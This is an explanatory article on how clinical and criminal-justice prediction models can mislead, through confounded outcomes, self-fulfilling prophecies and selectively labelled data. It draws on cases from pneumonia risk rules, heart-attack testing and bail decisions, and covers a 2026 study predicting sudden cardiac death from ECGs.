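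One of the programs under evaluation produced simple rules that people could read. It learned from the hospital data that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger.

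Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is accurate and well calibrated, but only for patients who get intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the 20% risk of staying at home, which is hard to estimate because the records contain few patients with asthma who did.

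The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its two datasets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could also have corrected how the network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without patients with asthma. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received more intensive care.

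Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. They used 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843, and it again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

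A doctor who spots such a pattern can delete the graph or redraw it. Deleting it may not be enough, because other features, such as wheezing, can indicate asthma. Redrawing it requires someone to estimate how dangerous pneumonia would be for people with asthma who didn't get intensive care. That estimate is an expert judgment that replaces the misleading outcome data. The corrected model would look less accurate when tested on held-out patients, because those with asthma also got intensive care and so did better than it would predict.

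As with process signals, whether the pattern needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana argued that the original model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment.

### When using a model makes its predictions come true

Hospitals can also change outcomes by acting on a model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or rises. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis.

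Suppose the hospital has always given every patient radiotherapy, and its records cover 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months after treatment, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive, so the model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Suppose that without it, the same 60 patients in the first group would be alive at six months, but only 20 in the second.

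For a model that gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the 100 survivors have slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 non-survivors have fast-growing ones, so the AUC is 0.60. When only patients with slow-growing tumours get it, the shares are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67)/2, or 0.71.

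| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Nobody | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Only fast-growing | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

The hospital causes 20 more deaths by following the model, and the model's AUC goes up. If the hospital had instead treated nobody before and began to treat the patients with the worse prognosis, it would save 20 lives, but the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the helpful one.

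Calibration is more sensitive to this problem. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but under the new policy only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either the treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore mean that the model has helped patients, harmed them or been used on different ones.

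A common response to poor calibration is to update the model on recent data. Here, the updated model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would be well calibrated from then on, and its predictions would appear to confirm that these patients were hardly worth treating.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, in which a harmful policy could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects weren't unusually large. They don't document a real hospital where this happened, but they point out that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients who are expected to do badly, so the first step of the example is realistic.

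*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients if a model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%, and this includes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. The transplant patients' survival may get worse because they can't have the treatment. If ECMO later improved enough to help them, the hospital's data wouldn't show the improvement, because none of them would be receiving ECMO.

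*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But those doctors may have noticed that their patients were stronger than the records suggested, so the results may not apply to the patients they didn't treat. A randomised trial avoids this problem.

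### Testing only the patients doctors suspect

Sometimes the outcome is missing for most patients because of a doctor's decision. For example, a hospital's records show whether a patient has a blocked heart artery only if someone ordered a test. Economists call such data selective labels because the decision-maker selects which cases get a label.

Suppose 1,000 emergency patients look the same in the records. The doctors test 200 of them, perhaps those who look pale and sweaty, and find a blocked artery in 60. Another 40 of the 800 untested patients have one, but nobody knows. The true rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A model trained only on the tested patients would learn a rate of 60 out of 200, or 30%. A model trained with all the untested patients counted as healthy would learn 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

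Held-out data can't reveal either error, because it is missing the same results. The first error also grows with the doctors' skill, because the more they notice that isn't in the records, the less the tested patients resemble the untested ones. If the doctors had tested patients at random, about 10% of the tests would have been positive and the model would have learned the right rate.

### Comparing doctors who see similar patients

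Researchers can recover some of the missing information if doctors differ in how often they order tests. Suppose patients arrive at random during two teams' shifts, and each team sees 1,000 patients like those above.

| | Patients tested | Blocked arteries found | Share of tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-testing team | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| High-testing team | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Difference | 200 | 20 | 10% |

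Because the teams see similar patients, the high-testing team's additional 200 tests show what the low-testing team would have found by testing more. The rate among these additional patients is

(80 − 60) / (400 − 200) = 10%.

This is a third of the low-testing team's average, so that average is a poor guide to the value of one more test. The comparison doesn't cover the 600 patients neither team would have tested.

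The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the teams must see similar patients, which would be false if the high-testing team worked on nights when sicker people come in. Second, when the outcome is later health rather than a test result, the teams must differ only in how much they test, because better treatment by the high-testing team would also improve its patients' health. Third, the high-testing team must test everyone the other team would have tested.

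The third assumption fails if one team is less skilled at choosing whom to test. Suppose the high-testing team's 400 tests also found only 60 blocked arteries, because it tested many healthy people and missed some of the sick ones. The formula would give a rate of 0%, although 40 of the 800 patients the other team didn't test have a blocked artery.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) modeled how radiologists diagnose pneumonia and attributed 39% of the variation in their decisions to differences in skill. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more readily, because they were less able to tell which patients had it and considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. Chan and colleagues warn that studies comparing decision-makers can be highly misleading if they ignore differences in skill.

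### Over-testing and under-testing for heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with a model's predictions. It found that doctors tested patients who were predictably at low risk and didn't benefit. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients later had serious complications or died.

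The evidence of over-testing is more direct than the evidence of under-testing, because only tested patients have results. If an untested patient later dies, the death doesn't prove that the doctor made a mistake. The patient may have died of something else, or the doctor may have known that the patient was too frail for any treatment the test could lead to.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the fact that some shifts test more patients than others. Frail patients should be about as common on both kinds of shift, so frailty can't explain why outcomes differ between them. The comparison confirmed both the over-testing and the under-testing.

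In slides from a 2021 talk, Mullainathan compared testing rates on high-testing and low-testing shifts at each level of predicted risk. The low-testing shifts had cut valuable tests as well as wasteful ones. To see why that matters, suppose a hospital divides its patients into two groups of 1,000 according to the model's predictions:

| Predicted risk | Tests, low-testing shifts | Tests, high-testing shifts | Blocked arteries found, low-testing | Blocked arteries found, high-testing |
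|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 200 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 300 | 400 | 90 | 110 |

If every shift tested as little as the low-testing ones, the hospital would run 200 fewer tests per 2,000 patients but miss 21 blocked arteries, 20 of them in the high-risk group. If it tested 100 low-risk patients and 400 high-risk ones, it would run 100 fewer tests and miss only one blocked artery.

Earning more by testing more might explain why doctors order wasteful tests, but it wouldn't lead them to skip tests for the patients most likely to need them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors make systematic errors of judgment. They offer suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs of a heart attack, such as chest pain. A policy that only discouraged testing would leave those errors in place.

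The design is one of the better ways to show that a model detects something doctors miss, because it doesn't use the doctors' diagnoses as the reference standard. It still relies on the assumptions above. If staff on high-testing shifts also monitor patients more closely, some of the benefit could come from the monitoring.

### Judges and bail

Bail decisions also leave some outcomes unobserved. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for trial, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A model trained on released defendants may overestimate or underestimate the risk of the jailed ones, who may have seemed threatening or unreliable in ways the records don't show.

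In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided guessing at the missing outcomes by starting with the most lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear in court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, and 15 fail to appear. The researchers can use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. If 6 of those 10 had failed to appear, jailing all 10 would leave 80 people released, 12 of whom failed to appear. That is three fewer than under the stricter judge, with the same number of people in jail.

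This calculation uses only outcomes that the court recorded. It requires the two judges to have similar cases, but the stricter judge doesn't have to jail everyone the lenient one would. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges using the model's ranking could have reduced failures to appear without jailing more people, or jailed fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

The comparison tests the model together with the lenient judge, who has already removed 10 defendants. If that judge noticed something alarming about them that the records omit, the model's results benefit from it. Judges may also consider things other than the chance of a missed court date, such as how violent a new crime might be or whether a defendant has children to look after. Scoring only on court appearances would count some decisions made for those reasons as mistakes, which is the same problem as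 scoring patients by cost.

### What remains with weaker assumptions

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) examines what researchers can conclude about a judge's decisions if they don't know what the judge noticed about each defendant, how harmful the judge thinks each kind of error is, or what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Without assumptions about these unknowns, they can conclude almost nothing. A judge who jails a group with a low failure rate might in every case have had good reasons that researchers can't see, or might consider failures by that group to be worse.

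Rambachan shows that two restrictions are enough to detect some of a judge's mistakes. First, researchers must name characteristics, perhaps age, that may help predict an outcome but shouldn't affect how bad the judge thinks that outcome is. Second, they need some limit on what the missing outcomes could be, which they can get from lenient judges' cases.

Suppose a strict judge sees 100 older and 100 younger defendants who face similar charges and differ only in age. The judge releases 60 of the older defendants, of whom 6 fail to appear in court, and jails the other 40. Lenient judges release 95 of every 100 similar older defendants, and 11 of those fail to appear. The other 5 might all have appeared or all have failed to, so between 11 and 16 of every 100 older defendants would fail to appear if all were released. Six of these are among the people the strict judge released, so between 5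 and 10 of the 40 in jail, or 12.5% to 25%, would have failed to appear if released.

In the younger group, the same judge releases 70 people, and 28 of them (40%) fail to appear. The judge therefore released younger defendants who were more likely to fail to appear than the defendants jailed from the other group, even if the jailed defendants' failure rate is as high as the data allow. Neither strictness nor private information can explain this, because a judge who used private information well would have jailed some of the younger defendants first. The judge must have misjudged how risk differs between the groups.

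The argument doesn't require judges to be equally skilled, and it requires no guess about the 5 people whom even the lenient judges jailed. But it gives a range instead of a single number and detects only large mistakes. If the released younger defendants had failed 20% of the time, the test would not have detected a mistake, even if the true rate among the jailed older defendants was 12.5%. Without the lenient judges' decisions, the failure rate among those 40 people could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Rambachan applied the method to New York's bail decisions and found that some judges did make systematic mistakes of this kind.

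## Sudden cardiac death predicted from ECGs

Sudden cardiac death is a more useful outcome to predict than death from any cause, because a treatment exists. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* defines sudden cardiac death as an unexpected death within an hour from a heart-related cause. Many of these deaths begin with an arrhythmia in which the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, race (ventricular tachycardia) or quiver without pumping (ventricular fibrillation). An implanted defibrillator can detect such a rhythm and end it with an electric shock, but it is hard to decide who should have one.

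In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer, who had also led the study of the cost-based algorithm, published a paper in *Nature* with four colleagues. It describes a network that predicts sudden cardiac death from a ten-second ECG. They trained and tested the network on more than 440,000 ECGs from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates.

### How doctors choose patients now

Doctors mainly rely on the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They measure it with ultrasound. A healthy heart pumps out about 55% to 70%, according to *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor. Obermeyer's team counted 35% or less as reduced.

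The measure selects many people who turn out not to need a defibrillator. About two-thirds of the devices implanted in patients considered high-risk never deliver a shock, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Electrical Signal in the Heart*. It also misses most of the people who die. The study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the team's replies, describes an earlier version of the network and gives enough detail to work out where the sudden deaths occurred:

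| Ejection fraction | Share of ECGs | Followed by sudden death within a year | Share of all sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or less | 2% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Above 35% | 20% | 0.8% | 30% |
| None on record | 78% | 0.3% | 51% |

These figures count ECGs, so a patient with several recordings appears more than once. About half of the sudden deaths were among people with no ejection fraction on record. Better use of ultrasound results wouldn't have helped them, but a network that reads ECGs could have given them all a risk score. Obermeyer's team acknowledged that the low death rate among people without a recorded ejection fraction also suggests doctors are fairly good at choosing whom to scan.

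### Labels from death certificates

Sudden cardiac deaths are hard to identify because often nobody recorded the heart's rhythm at the time. A researcher on a separate project told touchCARDIO that about half of all cardiac deaths are sudden, but that death records label only a minority of them that way.

Missing labels do limited harm if they are missing at random. If death certificates identified only half of the sudden deaths, a group with a recorded rate of 7% would have a true rate of about 14%, and the ranking of patients would hardly change. But doctors may be more likely to certify a death as sudden cardiac death when they know the person had heart disease. The network could then learn to recognise people with diagnosed heart disease instead of those most likely to die suddenly.

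Sudden death is also rare. It followed only about 0.5% of the ECGs within a year, so there were few examples to learn from. The team therefore trained a standard 64-layer network on several related tasks. One was to predict sudden death among all patients, over periods from six months to two years. Another was to distinguish sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths, using only patients who had died. Training on this task steers the network away from signs of general frailty, which are common in both groups. The network also learned to estimate the ejection fraction of patients who had had an ultrasound.

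### The lockbox

Researchers who try many versions of a model on the same test patients tend to keep one that did well partly by luck. To prevent this, Obermeyer's team locked away 40% of the Swedish data when they received it. They trained an earlier version of the network on 30% and tested it on another 30%. During peer review, they told the editors that they would retrain the network on the 60% they had already used, freeze it, and only then run it on the locked 40%.

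Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the results from the locked data, which included 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80.

| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Swedish data used for training | 30% | 60% |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death in Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share of the sample flagged as high-risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
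| Annual rate of sudden death in that group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Annual rate with a reduced ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC for recorded arrhythmias in the US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for arrhythmic cardiac arrests in Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The AUC rose on new patients, perhaps because the training set had doubled. If luck had inflated the first Swedish result, the AUC should have fallen. The lockbox test is good evidence against overfitting, but it can't show whether the model relies on shortcuts, because the locked ECGs came from the same region as the rest.

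The AUC of 0.872 is also hard to compare with other results. UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026) describes models for a similar task that use both ECGs and health records. But Ahola, Vehkaoja and Hernesniemi warn in *Comparing Tree-Based, MLP, and CNN Models for ECG-Based Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction* that published models differ too much in design and testing for reliable comparisons between studies. Some of the 0.872 probably reflects age, since the test covered adults of all ages up to 80 and networks can estimate age from an ECG.

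### Whom the network flags

The team based the cut-off for high risk on defibrillator trials, where the median rate of sudden death among patients without the device was 4.9% a year. In the published results, the network's high-risk group was slightly larger than the group with a reduced ejection fraction (2.2% of the sample versus 1.9%) and had a higher death rate. Per 100,000 ECGs, the network's group would include about 154 that were followed by sudden death, compared with 87 in the low-ejection-fraction group. The difference was much smaller in the earlier version, at about 107 versus 94.

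Most sudden deaths still occur outside the high-risk group. The earlier version flagged 20% of all sudden deaths at its chosen cut-off. In the published high-risk group, 93% of ECGs were not followed by a sudden death within a year.

Of the patients flagged by the published version, 86.1% did not have a known reduced ejection fraction. This group can include patients with no ejection fraction on record, as well as any whom ultrasound had wrongly cleared. In the earlier version, the corresponding share was about 81%, and roughly two-thirds of those ECGs came from people with no ejection fraction on record. The network's advantage for these people is that it can use an ECG when no ultrasound result is available.

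The comparison is more demanding among patients who had an ultrasound. Patient Care Online reports that the published network identified a group with normal ejection fractions whose rate of sudden death was 6.4%, compared with 4.6% among patients with reduced ejection fractions. Among patients with low ejection fractions, the earlier version flagged 15% of ECGs. Sudden death followed within a year for 11.6% of the flagged ECGs and about 3.1% of the rest.

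The network therefore adds information to the yes-or-no rule that doctors use, but it may add less to the exact ejection fraction. Under the rule, a heart that pumps out 15% of its blood and one that pumps out 34% both have a reduced ejection fraction. The network had been trained to estimate ejection fraction, so it could separate such patients partly by estimating what the ultrasound had already measured. The ejection fraction also added information to the network's predictions, and patients who did badly on both measures had by far the worst survival.

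The study compared the network with a single measurement, so its results don't show that the network predicts better than a cardiologist, who would also know about a patient's fainting spells, family history and earlier heart attacks.

### The placebo test

A network trained on sudden deaths could still have learned to recognise patients who are generally ill or whom doctors are worried about. Obermeyer's team checked for this with a negative control, which they called a placebo test. They measured how well the network separated people who died of non-arrhythmic causes from controls, then compared this with its performance on arrhythmic cardiac arrests.

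In the earlier version, the AUC for the non-arrhythmic deaths was 0.585, significantly lower than the AUC for arrhythmic arrests (P < 0.001). If the network were only detecting frailty or age, it should have predicted both about equally well. This test is especially useful because the networks trained on all-cause death in earlier studies would probably have failed it.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.585 was 0.545 to 0.662, so the network predicted non-arrhythmic deaths slightly better than chance. The test also doesn't rule out a process signal specific to heart patients, such as a pattern left by a cardiology clinic's ECG machine.

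One referee noticed that in the Swedish data, sudden deaths increased faster than recorded ventricular arrhythmias as predicted risk rose. The referee asked whether the highest-risk group contained more deaths that no defibrillator could have prevented. The team replied that the riskiest patients may die before anyone can record the rhythm. In a simulation, a drop of about 10% in testing among the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce a similar pattern. This shows only that missing recordings could explain the data, and the team added both possibilities to the paper.

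### Three countries, three outcomes

The team also tested the network, without retraining it, on about 250,000 ECGs from a health system in San Diego and 4,107 from a hospital in Taipei. Neither dataset had the outcome used in the Swedish data, but the San Diego records showed whether doctors had recorded ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia within a year. The Taipei ECGs came from a case-control study of patients who later had a cardiac arrest and emergency patients who didn't. Only about 67 of those ECGs preceded an arrhythmic arrest, so the earlier version's AUC of 0.769 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.722 to 0.875).

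A referee objected that the validation involved fundamentally different populations and outcomes. It used recorded arrhythmias as a proxy for sudden death, and people in a Taiwanese emergency department differ from the general Swedish population. The referee called it "forced" and suggested moving some of the validation to the supplement or removing it.

Obermeyer's team kept the tests in the main text, with clearer warnings. They argued that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Death certificates miss some sudden cardiac deaths and wrongly label other deaths as sudden cardiac deaths, while a recorded arrhythmia misses people who die before reaching a monitor. The Taiwanese registry relied on detailed investigation of each case, which many cardiologists trust more than certificates, but it is small. A network that had learned only how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates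 would be unlikely to do well on all three measures.

That is a good reason to keep the tests, but the referee is right that the three AUCs can't show whether the network works better in one country than another, because they aren't all for the same outcome. The earlier version was also tested on recorded arrhythmias in Sweden, where its AUC was 0.743, compared with 0.792 in the US.

The team offered two explanations for this surprising result. First, Americans' predicted risks varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points compared with 0.9 in Sweden, and patients who differ more are easier to rank. Second, they argued that American hospitals record arrhythmias more completely because insurers pay more when a patient has one. They tried to compare how often the two systems monitored patients' heart rhythms but found too few Swedish records.

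Better recording could also make the network look more accurate than it is, if American doctors mostly monitor the patients they worry about and the network detects signs of that worry. This problem is less likely to affect the Taiwanese result, because people can notice a cardiac arrest without a monitor.

The US test also shows that a cut-off is hard to move between countries. Another referee asked how a new hospital would decide whom to flag without knowing the spread of risk among its patients. The team then applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, to the American ECGs, and it flagged 22.6% of them, compared with 1.8% in Sweden. The flagged Americans had a high rate of recorded arrhythmia, 10.9% a year, but no hospital could offer intensive follow-up to nearly a quarter of the people who have an ECG. For the published version, Patient Care Online reports a rate of 29.1%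 among the riskiest 2.2% of American ECGs, compared with 3.8% overall.

### Turning a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

The team built a second network, a variational autoencoder, to find out what the first had detected. The autoencoder learns to compress each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the heartbeat from that list. Small changes to the numbers then produce new heartbeats that still look realistic.

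The researchers started with a real ECG from a low-risk patient and changed it in small steps. If z is the list of numbers, G(z) the heartbeat drawn from it and R the predicted risk, a step of this kind has the form

new z = z + η · ∇R(G(z)),

where ∇R(G(z)) is the direction in which a small change in z raises the risk fastest, and η sets the size of the step. According to Code & Cure, the process took several thousand steps, and the result was like a film of a normal heartbeat gradually becoming a dangerous one.

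The drawing network keeps the changes realistic. Without it, the easiest way to raise the predicted risk might be to add faint noise that no heart would produce. A heatmap could show which part of the trace affects the prediction, but this method also shows what a riskier version of that part would look like.

Some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, including a leftward shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity. The one new change appeared in lead aVL, which records the heart's electrical signal from the upper left and is one of the 12 views in a standard ECG. In each heartbeat, the signal spreading through the ventricles produces a tall spike. In the low-risk version, the trace drops sharply from the peak, dips below the baseline and comes back up. In the high-risk version, it slopes down more slowly, which cardiologists call a slur, and never goes below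 the baseline.

The film shows what the network responds to in artificial heartbeats, so the team also had to look for the slur in real ones. They measured how steeply each trace rose and fell, and how abruptly its slope changed. A slurred wave has low values on both. They then tested whether these measures predicted sudden death after adjusting for heart rate, the direction of the electrical activity and the standard ECG intervals.

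The adjustment for direction was important because, as a referee pointed out, a missing dip in aVL also occurs with left anterior fascicular block, a known conduction fault that shifts the heart's electrical direction. After the adjustment, the slope in aVL still predicted sudden death, about as strongly as the direction did. A slope one standard deviation gentler was associated with a risk about 0.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 0.5%. The measure of how abruptly the slope changed did not significantly predict sudden death in aVL, although it did in several other leads.

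### How much of the signal is the slur?

A referee was surprised that a change in one lead mattered so much, and asked how well the network would do with aVL alone. The team trained 12 new networks, each on a single lead, and compared them with the simple slope measures.

| Predictor (earlier version) | AUC | Sudden deaths among the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Slope measures in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% to 1.6% |
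| Network given only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Networks given any one lead | 0.78 to 0.82 | 2% to 5% |
| Network given all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The slope measures did little better than guessing, with AUCs of at most 0.63 in any lead. The 1.8% of patients ranked riskiest by slope in aVL died suddenly at about three times the average rate, compared with 12 times when the full network did the ranking. A cardiologist who learned to recognise the slur would therefore have only a small part of the network's information, but might do somewhat better than the slope measures, which summarise the slur crudely.

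In addition, several leads gave higher AUCs than aVL, and the team told the referee that this had challenged their expectations. The slur is most visible to people in aVL, but the information about risk is spread across nearly the whole ECG. The study's claim to have found a new sign is better supported than the impression that this sign explains the network's predictions.

The single-lead results also matter for home screening, since a smartwatch records only one lead, similar to lead I. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the researchers describe the loss of performance on consumer devices as minor. With lead I alone, the AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, but the rate of sudden death among the riskiest 1.8% fell from 6.1% to 3.4%. The second drop matters more for choosing a small group to investigate.

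### Scarring in the heart

Obermeyer's team suspects that the slur comes from a disorderly spread of electricity through the heart muscle, perhaps because of fibrosis, a form of scarring. Scar tissue conducts electricity poorly and can set off arrhythmias. The MRI scans available for some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis. Scarring throughout the muscle would also fit the finding that nearly every lead carries some of the signal.

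Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that no biopsies have confirmed it. Doctors don't choose patients for heart MRI at random, so the scanned patients may have had more scarring than other people with the same ECG pattern. The team labelled the explanation speculative in the paper at a referee's request.

### Would defibrillators help these patients?

A high risk of sudden death doesn't guarantee that a defibrillator would prevent it. The team looked for evidence among patients who already had one, using a regression of the form

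death = a + b · High + c · Device + d · (High × Device) + error,

where "High" is 1 for high-risk ECGs and "Device" is 1 for patients with a defibrillator. The coefficient d measures whether high-risk patients with a device die less often than their risk and the device would separately predict.

Suppose 2% of low-risk patients without a device die, and 3% of those with one die, because doctors implant devices in sicker people. If 10% of high-risk patients without a device die, the expected rate for those with one is 10 + (3 − 2), or 11%. If 6% of those with one die, d is −5 percentage points, and the death rate is 45% below the expected rate.

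In the published study, the reduction was 54.4%. Patient Care Online and ScienceAlert describe this as a reduction in sudden cardiac death, while HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) doesn't specify the cause of death. The earlier version estimated a 60.3% reduction in deaths from any cause.

This calculation assumes that doctors' choices change the death rate by the same amount in both risk groups, which could easily be false. A doctor may be willing to implant a device in a fairly healthy patient with cancer, but not in one whose heart is also failing. High-risk patients with devices would then be unusually healthy for their group, and would have a lower death rate even if the devices did nothing.

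The team checked the method by applying it to patients with a reduced ejection fraction, and the estimated benefit was close to the one found in randomised trials. This makes the estimate for high-risk ECGs more credible, but doctors have guidelines for choosing among patients with a reduced ejection fraction and none for choosing patients using this network. Obermeyer and his co-authors write that randomised trials are needed.

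Outside researchers can check only part of the work. The team had not released the network's trained settings at the time of peer review, citing uncertainty about European data-protection law. But anyone can calculate the slope measures from an ordinary ECG, and the Taiwanese data are public. Obermeyer co-founded Nightingale Open Science, which hosts those data, and Dandelion Health, a health data company, according to Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death* (2024).

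Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*, praised it for extracting new knowledge from a test that cardiologists have studied for a century. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and had no part in the study, told *Scientific American* that "there is much more research to be done" before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

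Obermeyer doesn't recommend implanting one based on the network's score either. He suggests using the score to decide who needs further tests. His team is working with health systems in Sweden, Taiwan and the US to search their stored ECGs for high-risk patients. Doctors could then offer these patients a wearable monitor that records their heart rhythm continuously.

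## Turning a model's signal into something experts can check

The slur in lead aVL gave cardiologists something to look for in an ECG, but most models give doctors only a score. Pierson's knee model predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, yet nobody can say which features of the knee it used. Without a description of those features, radiologists can't look for them and surgeons can't repair them. Some researchers try to turn a model's signal into a feature that people can name, learn to recognise and test.

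### Why a heatmap isn't enough

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, illustrate the limits of heatmaps with a network that tells cats from dogs. A heatmap might highlight the whiskers, but it wouldn't show whether longer, shorter or more even whiskers make an animal look more like a cat. The claim that whiskers matter is too vague to test on new photographs, whereas someone could test the claim that cats have longer whiskers than dogs by measuring the whiskers.

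Heatmaps are even less helpful when a prediction depends on the whole image. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to estimate people's ages from police photographs, and the heatmap highlighted nearly the entire face, because age affects almost all of it.

### From a score to a named feature

Their alternative has four steps:

1. Create pairs of examples that differ mainly in the model's score.
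2. Show the pairs to people outside the research team and ask them to describe the difference.
3. Ask other people to rate the described feature in real cases that the model didn't train on.
4. Test whether the ratings predict the outcome, and how much of the model's signal they carry.

The pairs are artificial because real examples differ in too many ways. Suppose faces vary in 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all people. Two random faces will differ in about 50 of them. If only one feature affects the score, people comparing the faces will mostly notice differences that don't matter. As in the ECG study, a second network makes gradual changes that raise the score while keeping the example realistic.

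The researchers have strangers describe the pairs, rather than doing it themselves, because of what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the Rorschach test problem. People see their own ideas in inkblots, and a research team might do the same with altered faces. If many strangers independently describe the same difference, it is more likely to come from the model.

In the last step, researchers can regress the model's score on the ratings to measure how much of the score the feature accounts for. Separately, they can compare how well the ratings and the score each predict the outcome. The feature's share of the score can be very different from its share of the model's predictive power. Suppose a score is the sum of two unrelated features of a photograph, neat hair with a variance of 1 and brightness with a variance of 3. Neat hair accounts for a quarter of the variation in the score, but ratings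 of neat hair account for all of the model's predictive power if the outcome depends only on neat hair, and none of it if the outcome depends only on brightness.

### Faces and bail decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried the procedure on arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail the defendant until trial. Because the labels were the judges' decisions rather than outcomes, the network could learn which facial features predict that a judge will jail someone, but not which defendants would commit crimes or whether the judges were right.

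In 9,604 held-out cases, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. The network's AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used facts such as the charge and criminal record. The quarter of defendants with the highest scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. People arrested for violent crimes went to jail only 4.8 points more often than people arrested for other crimes.

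Before looking for anything new, the researchers checked the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of the artificial pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 participants each looked at 50 pairs of artificial faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail, such as 13% and 41%. Participants guessed which face had the higher prediction and saw the right answer after each guess. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. People who practised on real mugshots were right about the judge's decision only 51.4% of the time. Nearly 40% of those who saw the artificial pairs said the difference was how well-groomed the person looked.

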